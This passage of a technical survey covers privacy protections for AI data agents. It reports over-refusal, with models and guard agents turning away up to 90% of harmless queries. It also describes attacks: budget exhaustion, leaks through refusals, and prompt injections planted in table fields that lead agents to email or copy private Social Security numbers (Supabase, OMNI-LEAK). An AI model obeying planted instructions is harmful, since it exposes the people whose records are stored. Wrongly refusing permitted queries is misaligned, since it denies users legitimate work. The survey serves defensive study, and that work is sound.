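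Snowflake's *CREATE PRIVACY POLICY* sets the default budget at 233 per week. A guarantee with ε = 233 allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor with 102 digits, so it offers no meaningful worst-case protection. If each aggregate (a single count, sum or average) used 0.5 of the budget, simple addition would allow 466 aggregates a week. Snowflake probably allows more, because it estimates that a budget of 233 covers about 1,000 aggregates at 1 each, which means it uses a tighter rule than addition to total the privacy loss. If each repeated query had fresh noise, 466 answers would be enough to test whether four particular people have a condition, with about 96% accuracy at 100 queries per person.

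By default, Snowflake resets the recorded privacy loss to zero each week. According to Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets*, the reset lets analysts study newly added data, about which they have in theory learned nothing. That reason does not apply to rows that were there the week before. Over a year, the default weekly budgets add up to more than 12,000 for each outside account. Snowflake tracks each of these accounts separately, so 20 colluding companies would have 20 budgets. The owner can set the refresh to "never", but changing the budget limit later restores the weekly refresh unless the owner specifies "never" again. An administrator can also reset the tally by hand, which Snowflake suggests for analysts who have used up budget by accident.

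BigQuery attaches a privacy budget to a view, a saved query that others can use like a table. Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* gives an example with a budget of 25.6 and queries at ε = 10. The first two queries run, and the service blocks the third because it would bring the total to 30. Google notes that the example's values are unusually high because its dataset is tiny. But the owner can set the budget as high as 10¹⁵, which would not meaningfully limit privacy loss.

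Analysts choose the epsilon of each BigQuery query, up to the owner's maximum, so an agent can choose each epsilon based on earlier results. The service adds up the epsilons, which is safe even when they are chosen this way. Google's *Class DifferentialPrivacyPolicy* says that BigQuery deducts the epsilon before a query runs and refunds it if the query fails, so an agent that sends 50 queries at once cannot spend the same budget 50 times. The budget never refreshes, but a new view of the same data starts with a new budget, so an owner who creates a view for each team gives each team its own budget.

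Google Cloud's *Share sensitive data with data clean rooms* warns that these rules may not block every query designed to extract raw data, and recommends that owners approve a fixed set of query templates in advance. An agent restricted to approved templates cannot explore the data freely, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

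## Using up the budget and the computing resources

A privacy budget works only if the interface stops answering when the budget runs out, so anyone who can send queries may be able to cut off everyone else. Suppose a hospital sets a total epsilon of 10 for a dataset, and each query adds 0.1 to the running total. The budget then allows 100 queries. An agent that sends 25 queries per request uses it up in four requests, after which no analyst can query the data again.

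An attack that uses up the privacy budget does harm even after the attacker stops, unlike most attacks that overload a system. The spent budget does not come back, because analysts still have the answers. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) conclude in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* that the curator must then permanently stop answering queries about the database.

The four requests could come from a hostile agent or a wasteful one. An honest agent making about 13 queries per attempt, as Liu and colleagues recorded for o3, would exhaust the hospital's budget during its eighth request. Stored answers and hints about where to look would reduce that waste. A hostile agent can get around both by making every query slightly different, and it can choose the largest epsilon the interface allows. If there is no maximum per query, a single query at ε = 10 would use up the budget. The curator may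 see the same 25 queries in the log in either case, so the defences have to work without knowing the agent's intent.

### Spending that depends on the data

The amount of budget remaining can leak information. Haeberlen and colleagues showed this on PINQ, a research system that let analysts run their own programs on private data. An analyst's program examined one record at a time, and PINQ combined the results and added noise.

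In the attack, the program searches for one record, such as one showing that a patient called John Doe has HIV. If it finds the record, it runs a second query that uses a lot of budget. Otherwise it returns 0. The noisy result reveals almost nothing, but the analyst can also check the remaining budget. With a starting budget of 10, a main query that uses 0.1 and a second that uses 1, the remaining budget is 8.9 if John Doe has HIV and 9.9 if he does not. This figure has no noise, so the analyst learns for certain whether the record exists, and no finite epsilon bounds the privacy loss.

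The remedy is to set the budget deduction before the query runs. Haeberlen and colleagues built a system called Fuzz, in which analysts write programs in a restricted language. A checker uses only a program's text to calculate the most the program could reveal, and rejects it if that exceeds the remaining budget. The deduction is therefore the same whether or not John Doe is in the data. Airavat, another system of the time, was already safe from this attack because it made the deduction before running the query.

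An agent that can only send ordinary queries to a private interface cannot hide one query inside another. But if an agent reads the raw rows and then decides how many private queries to send, the remaining privacy budget depends on those rows and can leak information about them. A curator could create this leak by accident by giving one agent both kinds of access. Refunds can also leak information. BigQuery returns the epsilon when a query fails, which is safe only if the records cannot determine whether it fails.

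### Separate budgets or a shared one

If analysts share one budget, any analyst can use it up and lock out the rest. If each has a separate budget, a hostile agent can use up only its own, but colluding analysts can pool theirs into a larger total than a shared budget would allow. The table compares three arrangements for 20 analysts.

| Arrangement | Most that one hostile agent can use up | Total epsilon if all 20 collude |
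|---|---|---|
| 1 for each analyst | Its own budget | 20 |
| 1 shared by everyone | Everyone's budget | 1 |
| 1 for each analyst, 5 overall | A fifth of the overall budget | 5 |

Under the compromise in the last row, five hostile accounts can still end everyone's access. The compromise also weakens the privacy guarantee for each analyst, since Tholoniat and colleagues prove that when a shared limit applies alongside personal budgets, an analyst can learn more than their own budget permits, even if nobody colludes.

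Suppose many analysts each use part of their budget to query the same count, and send a second query only if the first answer looks high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true count is high, so if the interface refuses a new analyst's first query, that analyst learns something about the count without using any budget. In the worst case, the extra privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of analysts. The proof does not measure how much leaks in ordinary use, but it means the curator should promise only the overall limit of 5 and treat the personal limit as a way of dividing it among analysts.

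### Quotas in the advertising standard

Cheap domain names make the problem harder in the proposed standard for measuring adverts from the web standards body W3C. Tholoniat and colleagues designed Big Bird to protect the budget that all websites share in each browser.

In one attack, a user visits a malicious site that sends the browser through a chain of fake shops, each of which records an advert and requests a report. If each site can use 1 unit of a shared budget of 8, eight fake shops use it up in a single visit. A real shop the user visits later in the same period receives an empty report. If the malicious site attracts enough visitors, honest advertisers can no longer measure their adverts.

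Limiting the number of requests would hurt honest sites, because many requests use no budget. Limiting the budget spent per hour would miss an attacker who works slowly. Big Bird instead uses a feature of honest measurement, which is that people see an advert on one site and later buy something on another. It sets three limits for each period:

- a quota on the budget that adverts from any one site can use;
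- a quota on the budget that reports requested on any one shop's site can use;
- a cap of two or three on the number of sites that one deliberate action, such as a click, can involve.

In the tests, the shop quota was 1, the shared budget was 8 and the cap was two sites per action. An attacker therefore needs at least eight sites and four deliberate user actions to exhaust one browser's budget, and must repeat this on every device it wants to affect.

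Quotas can also block honest use. Tholoniat and colleagues tested Big Bird on advertising data from 1.4 million devices. With the advert quota at 2 and no attack, the median error was 5.2%, the same as without quotas. With the quota at 0.5, Big Bird blocked 16.2% of reports and the median error rose to 14.0%. They also estimated that a shared budget of 8 would cover the needs of 85% of devices, but covering 99% would take a budget of 32, which would weaken the privacy limit for everyone.

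An attacker with many domains and many real visitors can still do damage. A malicious advertising partner can exhaust the quota of a site that works with it, although unrelated sites keep their access. The draft standard has adopted Big Bird's algorithm, which settled a problem that the standard's editors had said was blocking progress. As of August 2026, the standard was still under review.

Quotas should work better in a hospital, where staff accounts are harder to fake than domain names. If the hospital limits each analyst to a budget of 1 and each request to 0.5, the agent in the first example has to stop after five queries, and an attacker needs ten accounts to use up the total budget of 10. An honest request that needs 25 queries also stops after five, unless the agent can work with less accurate answers.

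### Paying only for the accuracy needed

Many of an agent's queries need only a rough answer. Finding the busiest ward, for example, takes less precision than reporting a final figure. The utility-first (or accuracy-first) approach described earlier suits these mixed needs. *APEx* (Ge, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) presents a system of this kind for exploring data.

The analyst gives a largest acceptable error, α, and a largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, β. For one count with Laplace noise, the cost is

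ε = ln(1/β) / α

The table shows the cost when β is 5%, and how many such counts the hospital's total of 10 would cover.

| Largest acceptable error | Epsilon per count | Counts from a total of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ±100 | 0.03 | 333 |
| ±30 | 0.1 | 100 |
| ±6 | 0.5 | 20 |
| ±3 | 1 | 10 |

APEx also chooses between several ways of adding noise, and this choice can affect how much privacy budget a query uses more than the accuracy setting does. One test on 32,561 US census records used 100 overlapping counts: people with capital gains under $50, under $100, and so on up to $5,000. One person can affect all 100 counts, so adding noise to each separately used ε = 1.87. Counting people in separate ranges and combining the results gave the same accuracy with ε = 0.10.

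For some queries, the amount of privacy budget used depends on the data. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a count is above 100, and accepts mistakes only if the true count is within 10 of that threshold. With the tiny failure probability that Ge and colleagues use in their example, adding Laplace noise uses an epsilon of 2.23. Their alternative starts with a small epsilon and increases it only if the answer is still unclear. It can stop at about 0.25 if the true count is 1,000, but it can use nearly 2.5, more than the Laplace method, if the count is close to 100.

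This looks like the leak in PINQ, since the remaining budget reveals whether the count was near the threshold. APEx avoids it by treating the privacy loss as part of the answer, so the epsilon it deducts covers what both reveal. It also uses a query's worst-case privacy loss, which does not depend on the records, to decide whether to run the query. Ge and colleagues note that their proof would fail if refusals depended on the actual loss.

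An agent could use such a system without weakening the guarantee, because the proof covers any analyst whose choices depend only on earlier queries and answers. It is less clear whether agents would use it well. Ge and colleagues tested programmed strategies for tasks such as finding duplicate citations, and their query language covers only a limited range of counting queries on one table. An agent might also request more accuracy than it needs because it faces no penalty for doing so. A hostile agent could request a count to within 0.3 and use up the whole budget of 10 at once, so the curator still needs to limit how much of the budget each query can use.

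Lahjouji and Colaco report that researchers have extended the accuracy-first approach to queries with several conditions. The approach only reduces how much of the budget each query uses, so an agent that never stops querying will eventually use up any budget.

### Requests that waste computing time

Agents also use tokens and database time. The table shows how often Wang and colleagues' four *drain* techniques made a request use more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless one.

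| Technique | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a comparison that needs a huge query | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
| Make the agent reconcile results from SQL and Python | 40% | Not tested | 12–20% |
| Offer many unpromising lines of investigation | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |
| Make the agent repeat or refine a search endlessly | 80% | 0% | 0–56% |

Databricks resisted almost all the *hijack* attacks but did worse than every open-source agent on three of these four. A wasteful request breaks no confidentiality rule, so the model has little reason to refuse. Databricks' agent may also be more thorough, and five times the tokens could be reasonable for a difficult question. The commercial figures are also less certain than the others because neither service exposes token counts or running times, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they judged success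 without them.

A better model reduces the number of successful attacks but does not stop them all. Across the four techniques on DB-GPT, 34 of 100 attacks succeeded with DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 with GPT-5.2 and 8 with Gemini 3 Flash.

The most extreme delays came from huge queries on LAMBDA, which ran on average 46.2 times as long as a harmless request. This average appears to cover only the nine attacks out of 25 that succeeded. Eight of those nine passed the researchers' 30-minute limit, so the figure depends heavily on that limit. In one case, the agent tried to pair every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table of the same size, about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a single query, so the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes.

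These tests did not measure use of the privacy budget, which does not always rise with computing time. A huge query can occupy the database for half an hour while drawing on the budget only once. An endless search made of small counts uses little computing time per step, but 100 steps at ε = 0.1 each would exhaust the hospital's budget.

### Limits on cost, steps and running time

Wang and colleagues identify missing controls behind these failures but do not test any defences. Three ordinary controls would address most of the waste.

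The first defence is for the database to estimate how many rows a query will produce before running it, so that the interface can refuse any query above a limit. A check based only on the sizes of the two tables would have flagged LAMBDA's query of 190 trillion pairs. But estimates can be badly wrong. If many rows share one customer number, matching two tables on that number can produce far more rows than expected, and an outsider who can add rows can cause this deliberately.

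The database itself therefore also needs to cancel queries that run too long, because an agent waiting for a reply may not be able to stop them.

Step limits prevent long chains of queries that each use few resources. A limit of ten queries per request would make the hospital's budget last for ten requests instead of four. A hostile user can send more requests, so the limit works only alongside a quota for each user. The limit also cuts off honest investigations, including the manager's 22 counts of readmissions, unless the agent can ask a person for more queries.

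On a private interface, limits on computation can leak information about the data. If a query is slow only when a particular patient is in the data, cancelling it for taking too long reveals that the patient is there, much as the running time would. These limits should therefore depend only on the form of the query and on table sizes that the curator is willing to make public. Restricting the interface to simple counts on one table also rules out enormous joins.

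## Refusing queries without leaking through the refusal

Cancelling a slow query can reveal that a particular patient is in the data, and so can any other refusal that depends on the records. Someone who queries a database through an agent can meet refusals from three places:

- A fixed rule refuses every query of a certain kind, such as a count of fewer than ten people.
- Query auditing checks a new query against earlier queries and answers before deciding whether to answer it.
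- The agent's model refuses because it judges that a request would break its instructions.

### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size blocks the simplest disclosure, a query about one person. Trackers get around the rule by padding the group. The rule also leaks information by itself, because the interface decides whether to refuse by comparing the true count with the minimum.

Suppose a hospital refuses to release any count below ten and adds noise to the counts it does release. An attacker knows enough facts to describe Bob uniquely and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker queries a group that excludes Bob, then shortens the group's range of birth dates one day at a time until the interface refuses. The group now almost certainly has nine people. The attacker then queries the same nine people plus anyone who fits Bob's description and has HIV. The interface answers if Bob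 has HIV, because the group then has ten people, and refuses if he doesn't. The noise doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only needs to know whether the interface refuses.

The curator can close this leak by comparing the noisy count, instead of the true count, with the minimum. The refusal then depends only on a number that already satisfies differential privacy. A refused query still uses its epsilon, and the minimum is enforced less exactly. With a minimum of ten and ε = 0.5, the interface would refuse a group of 12 about 18% of the time and answer for a group of eight equally often.

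Honest users lose access to results for small groups, which are often the ones they care about. In the earlier example, 31 and 40 readmissions over six wards average about five and seven per ward, so a minimum of ten would hide most of the ward counts that the manager's agent needed.

### How a refusal gives away the maximum

*A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) defines auditing as examining past actions to check whether they conformed with official policies. Offline auditing checks a finished list of answers for a breach. A query interface needs online auditing, which decides whether to answer each new query as it arrives. The obvious method is to compute the true answer, run the offline check as if the interface had released it, and refuse if the check finds a breach.

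*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that this method fails because the refusals leak information. Suppose three employees took a, b and c days of sick leave. An analyst queries the maximum of all three and gets 9, which does not show who took nine days. The analyst then queries the maximum of a and b.

| a | b | c | Maximum of a and b | What that answer would reveal | Auditor's decision |
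|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | c is 9 | Refuse |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 | Nobody's exact value | Answer 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Nobody's exact value | Answer 9 |

The auditor refuses only when a and b are both below 9. In that case c must be 9, so anyone who knows how the auditor works learns c from the refusal.

If the interface answers the maximum of a and b, the attacker asks for the maximum of a and c, then of b and c. Unless two people tie for the maximum, the interface refuses one of these queries, and the person left out of that query has the value 9. By repeating this on groups of three, the attacker learns the exact value of a third of the staff, using at most four queries per group. An agent could do this for a whole company in minutes, and the log would show that the auditor had correctly blocked every revealing answer.

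### Deciding without looking at the answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse a new query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the new query's true answer. The analyst has the same information and could run the same procedure to predict the decision, so the analyst learns nothing from a refusal. The journal version appeared in 2013 under the title *Denials leak information*.

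In the sick-leave example, a simulatable auditor considers every value the maximum of a and b could take, given that the maximum of all three is 9. Any answer below 9 would reveal that c is 9, so the auditor refuses the query whatever the true values are. The analyst still knows only that c is at most 9.

The auditor refuses some queries that it could safely answer. If the three values are different and each is equally likely to be the largest, an answer would expose c in only one case in three, so in the other two the auditor withholds a harmless answer. It also has to refuse the maximum of a, b and any number of new people, because an answer below 9 would again expose c. One analyst's early query can therefore block another analyst's later one, even though neither did anything wrong.

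Sums are easier to audit than maximums in one respect, because the auditor can check them without using the answers. If the interface has released the total for a, b and c, then releasing the sum of a and b reveals c by subtraction, whatever the numbers are. The auditor can write each query as a list of the people it covers and use linear algebra to check whether any combination of queries isolates one person. This check is therefore simulatable, provided the values could be any numbers.

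Yes-or-no data breaks that condition. If a query counts how many of two patients have a disease, a count of 2 reveals that both have it, and a count of 0 reveals that neither does. In a group of any size, it could turn out that everyone has the disease or that no one does, so a simulatable auditor that refused whenever some possible answer would reveal a value would have to refuse every count.

Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also defined a looser standard, under which the answers must not much change the probability that a person's value lies in any small interval. This standard also catches a leak that the stricter-sounding one misses, since learning that a salary is between £79,900 and £80,100 is nearly as harmful as learning it exactly. They showed how to audit sums under this standard without looking at the true answer. The auditor can generate many random datasets that fit the earlier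 answers, compute the new query's answer on each, and refuse if too many of those answers would expose someone.

Generating the datasets takes a lot of computation, because each one has to fit the whole history of answers, which keeps growing. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing online methods as demanding in time and memory. It calls these demands excessive for arbitrary totals when the policy is to prevent an attacker from narrowing a value to an interval, and proposes linear programming as a faster method.

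The protection auditing gives also depends on what the attacker already knows. An auditor might allow a query for the total salary of two colleagues because the total reveals neither salary, but either colleague can subtract their own salary and get the other's. To prevent this, the curator would have to list such knowledge in advance, and the list is longer when the attacker is an agent that collects facts from the web. Differential privacy doesn't require this list because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows.

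### When a spent budget can refuse safely

Refusing queries once the privacy budget runs out is safe if anyone who knew the earlier queries could have predicted the refusal. With a budget of 10 and ε = 0.1 per query, the interface refuses the 101st query whatever the records contain. The analyst can predict this by adding up the ε values, so the refusal is simulatable.

A refusal for lack of privacy budget can leak information if the amount of budget a query uses depends on the data. In the attack on PINQ, the remaining budget revealed whether a record existed. The interface can prevent this by fixing the amount before the query runs. Other checks can also leak. If the interface refuses a sum because one patient's costs exceed the cap, the refusal reveals that such a patient exists. The interface should instead reduce the patient's contribution to the cap and answer as usual.

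A shared budget is a partial exception, because a refusal can reveal something about the answers other analysts received. The overall limit still covers this leak, because the refusal depends only on answers released under that limit.

### Training a model to refuse

The agent's model can also refuse before any query reaches the database. SecureSQL (Song et al., 2024) tests how well models judge when to refuse. It has 932 test cases from 57 databases, each with written rules about what the user may not learn. The attacks request protected data directly, infer it from permitted answers, or combine an answer with prior knowledge. Most cases have only one question (the average is 1.15), so the benchmark provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over a conversation.

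*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method and a new benchmark to fill that gap. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who logged o3's queries.) The paper appeared in November 2025 and at the AAAI conference in 2026. The system, SafeNLIDB, takes the database's table and column names, the privacy rules, the earlier questions with their SQL queries, and the new question. It decides whether answering would break a rule and writes the SQL.

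The language model Llama 3 70B generated the training data from 2,000 artificial databases. For each one, it wrote a privacy rule, then sets of queries that together break the rule, and then plain-English questions to match the queries. The rules protect a column, certain rows, or a combination, such as a student's name together with a learning disability. Harmless counterparts replace the query that completes an attack, so the trained model could not pass by refusing anything that mentioned a sensitive column. The resulting dataset has 28,883 conversations of one to three questions, each with written reasoning about safety and about the SQL.

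Liu and colleagues trained a small model (Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B) in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the reasoning, the safety verdict and the SQL. It then generated eight attempts at each training case, and the researchers paired a fully correct attempt with a faulty one and trained the model to prefer the correct one. When only the verdict or only the SQL was wrong, they replaced the faulty attempt's correct half with the same half of the good attempt, so that the pair differed only in the mistake. They found that the second stage raised the Llama model's accuracy on their own benchmark from 75.6% to 84.6%, compared with 77.8% for ordinary preference training.

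### What the refusals catch, and whom they turn away

The new benchmark, ShieldSQL, has 540 cases: 292 attacks of nine types and 248 harmless conversations. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for the share of each attack type that three models correctly refused. The last two rows are calculated from the other results.

| Attack type | How it works | Llama 3 8B, untrained | GPT-4o | SafeNLIDB (Llama 3 8B) |
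|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Request the protected data outright | 50.0% | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Prompt injection | Claim in the request that the rules have changed | 54.6% | 57.6% | 81.8% |
| Attention redirection | Put harmless questions between the steps of an attack | 52.8% | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Extreme value | Find who has the lowest score, then a protected fact about whoever has the lowest score | 63.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
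| Boundary probing | Compare two ranges that differ by one person | 41.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| Complement | List everyone, then everyone without the condition | 52.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Enumeration | Try one identity number after another | 38.1% | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Aggregation | Combine sums, counts and averages | 53.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Progressive targeting | Get a harmless detail, such as a rank, then use it to find the name | 32.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
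| All attacks | | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Harmless conversations wrongly refused | | 42.7% | 9.3% | 15.7% |

SafeNLIDB caught more attacks than GPT-4o, a much larger model, but turned away more honest users. Each attack type has only 25 to 42 cases, so a gap of a few points on one type means little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

ShieldSQL also came from the same process as the training data, which favours SafeNLIDB. SecureSQL is a fairer test of how the model would work on a curator's own database. SafeNLIDB's overall accuracy on it was 64.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model refused 45.0% of direct requests for protected data, down from 74.1% before training, and 20.9% of harmless questions, down from 56.4%. The training mostly made it more willing to answer on unfamiliar databases. GPT-4o refused more of both, 88.2% of direct requests and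 54.5% of harmless questions.

Queries that passed the safety check could still get wrong answers. SafeNLIDB's SQL returned the right result for 34% of the harmless cases in ShieldSQL and 51% of those in SecureSQL.

Liu and colleagues also tested guard agents, which use a separate model to review the SQL before it runs. Even with the correct SQL supplied, the four versions refused between 73% and 90% of ShieldSQL's harmless conversations. Another comparison method ran the queries and refused if the results contained protected fields or values. This check can leak information the same way the auditor does in the sick-leave example, because whether it refuses depends on the result.

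An agent with access to the raw tables can leak information by refusing a query. If it looks up Bob's record and says it cannot discuss his diagnosis, but would have said "none recorded" for a healthy patient, the refusal discloses that Bob has a diagnosis. SafeNLIDB avoids this problem because it has access to the questions and the SQL but never the results.

### The comparison with differential privacy

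Liu and colleagues' comparison does not support their conclusion that SafeNLIDB has an overall advantage over differential privacy. They assume an ideal security score of about 100% for differential privacy instead of measuring it. They give it an accuracy of 0% on harmless questions because a noisy answer almost never matches the exact one, so if the true count is 40, an answer of 42.7 counts as just as wrong as 4,000.

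On ShieldSQL, differential privacy with correct SQL had an average error of 9.94 at ε = 0.1 and 1.03 at ε = 1. These figures are close to 1/ε, the average size of Laplace noise on a count. SafeNLIDB's average errors at the same settings were 9.57 and 0.95. SafeNLIDB adds no noise, so its error should not depend on ε. It does here because the researchers assigned each wrong SQL query the largest noise value instead of its actual error. A query that returned 4,000 instead of 40 would count as an error of a few units.

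The 85% benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of attacks that the model recognised. It does not limit how often a new kind of attack would succeed, or what an attacker learns from the attacks the model missed, which can be a full name and diagnosis. Someone who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Epsilon is a mathematical bound on how far the answers can shift an attacker's odds about any one person's data, whatever the method of attack, including methods not yet invented. An attacker can still learn something within that bound, so scoring it as 100% would also be wrong.

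SafeNLIDB and a Laplace interface could be compared by how accurately the best available attacker guesses a hidden value after using each system. The QuerySnout experiments use this measure, and the best possible attack on a Laplace interface with ε = 1 is right about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not measure this for SafeNLIDB. If they had, the result would be a lower limit on the leak, because someone might later find a better attack, while the figure for the Laplace interface is an upper limit.

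### Harmless queries that add up

Even a perfect judge of individual queries would allow both queries in a differencing attack, because neither is harmful by itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on the whole session, so disclosure controls need to track everything an agent has released.

SafeNLIDB reads the earlier questions in a conversation, but it was trained and tested only on conversations of up to three questions. Liu and colleagues found that most methods became less accurate as the conversation grew from one question to three, and that SafeNLIDB was less affected. The attacks on Diffix used between 32 and 3,500 queries, and no published test shows a model spotting the pattern in a history that long. Attention redirection was the hardest type of attack for both GPT-4o and SafeNLIDB, although it adds only one or two harmless questions. An attacker can also continue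 in a new session or from another account, where the model can't see the earlier questions unless the curator supplies them.

Auditing software handles a long history more reliably than a model does, because it applies the same linear algebra to the 3,000th query as to the third. But it can only check for the kinds of inference its designers defined, whereas a model might notice that a postcode and a rare job title together point to one person.

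### Long sessions

A long session can also weaken refusals that worked at the start, because query results crowd the privacy rules out of the model's context. Wang and colleagues tested this by sending a series of harmless analytical requests and then one that the rules forbade.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Four open-source agents (range) | 0–64% |
| Databricks | 0% |
| BigQuery | 24% |
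| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 12% |

The 0% among the open-source agents appears to belong to DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database, so it is not evidence that the agent refuses well. The 0% for Databricks is more meaningful because its agent often cited its policy when it refused. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the policy in the model's context throughout the session, for example by repeating it with every request, but they did not test this separately.

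Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so 12% is three successes and 28% is seven, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the forbidden request would have succeeded at the start of a session, so some of the 64% may be successes that would have happened anyway.

An interface's rules are in its code, so no amount of conversation can crowd them out.

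### The effect on honest users

Interface rules turn away honest users predictably, while a model's refusals are harder to anticipate.

| Refusal | What honest users lose | Can they predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Results for rare conditions, small wards and small towns | Yes, roughly |
| Simulatable auditing | Harmless answers, and more of them as the history grows | In principle, if they can see every earlier query |
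| Spent privacy budget | Every new answer after the limit | Yes, if the interface shows the balance |
| Model's judgement | 3% to 90% of harmless conversations in the ShieldSQL tests | No |

When a model refuses a query, the user can explain the purpose or reword the question, and the model may then answer. This helps a patient attacker as much as an honest researcher. Once a privacy budget is used up, rewording gets neither of them another answer, which frustrates the researcher but is the reason to have the limit.

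The two kinds of refusal work well together if the interface provides the privacy protection. When a model recognises a request for a named patient's diagnosis, it can refuse, explain why and suggest a question about a larger group, without using any epsilon. If it misses an attack, the noise and the budget still limit the damage. The curator can therefore tune the model to refuse less often than a model that is the only protection for raw tables, which would spare many of the honest users in the last row a refusal.

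## Agents taken over by text in the data

A model that refuses bad requests can still follow an attacker's instructions if the user's request is harmless and the instructions come from elsewhere. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an agent will read, and the agent obeys it as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The agent follows the source's instructions even though the source has no authority to direct it.

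### How the text reaches the agent

The hostile text can sit in a table cell, in the comment that describes a column, or in an uploaded file. It usually reaches the agent in five steps:

1. The attacker writes an instruction in a field open to outsiders, such as the comments box on a public form, and the organisation's software files it in a table.
2. Days or weeks later, an honest user asks the agent a question that involves that table.
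3. The agent's query returns the planted text along with the ordinary rows, and the text joins the user's request and the organisation's rules in the model's context.
4. The model treats the text as an instruction and sends another query, using whatever access rights the agent has at that moment.
5. The agent puts the results where the attacker can read them, such as in an email or a public table.

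The attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the form's contents as plain data, which is possible because a database reads SQL by a fixed grammar. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that this remedy does not work for language models, because they have no clear separation between code and data.

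In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack of this kind on Supabase, a database service for app developers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a developer asking a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025; MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools), the agent could then write private data back into a text field that the attacker could see. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it.

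### OMNI-LEAK

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, measured how often such an attack succeeds when several agents work together. In their system, an orchestrator agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to a SQL agent and an agent that sends emails. The staff database has a public table and a private table that includes Social Security numbers. Only privileged users can access the private table, and other users' SQL agents cannot detect that it exists.

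An attacker who lacks access to the Social Security numbers plants text in the department-name field of a public table. When a user with that access asks an ordinary question about departments, the SQL agent reads the text, fetches the numbers and tells the orchestrator to send them on. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 tests on each of five models. They combined ten attack texts, each in two versions, with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and repeated every combination ten times. One version of each text named the private table and column, while the other was written for an attacker who did not know the database's structure. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

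They also tested systems without an email agent, using planted text instructing the SQL agent to copy the private data into the public table. The results table shows the average number of user requests per successful attack. The ranges cover the three database sizes and a few entries that differ between the published tables.

| Model | Email, structure known | Email, structure unknown | Copy to public table, structure known | Copy to public table, structure unknown |
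|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–13 | 4 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–33 | 14–20 | 3–4 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 8–10 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 1 success in 1,500 tests | No successes | 16–100 | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes | 9–12 | 78–500 |

Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked data by email and often identified the planted text as suspicious. But when the attacker knew the database's structure, it copied the private data into the public table in about one request in ten. Naik and colleagues suggest that its training may have taught it to recognise phishing messages with suspicious email addresses, though they did not test this. Its perfect score in the email tests is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

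Mixing models can also weaken the system. With GPT-4.1 mini as the SQL agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator, an attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator never received the original wording, which it might have flagged as an attack.

The size of the database made no consistent difference to the attacks' success rate. The attacks disrupted ordinary work, which might alert users that something was wrong. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of harmless questions correctly without an attack and 62–65% with one.

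Naik and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds only once in 500 requests could leak a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that each person sends one request a day and that every request involves the planted row, as the test questions were designed to do. The chance of at least one leak in 500 such requests is about 63%. In a large table, most requests would not involve the planted row, so a real leak could take much longer.

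### Injected queries, injected code and forged permissions

Three of the *hijack* techniques that Wang and colleagues tested use planted text to take over an agent. An injected query is a piece of SQL in a data field that the agent copies into its next query. Injected code works the same way with Python or operating system commands. Forged permissions are false claims in the data about who the user is or what they may read. The table shows how often each technique succeeded, and each figure is based on 25 tests.

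| System | Injected query | Injected code | Forged permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents (range) | 0–48% | 16–68% | 24–56% |
| Databricks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BigQuery | 24% | Not tested | 0% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% | 24% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% | 0% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% | 16% |
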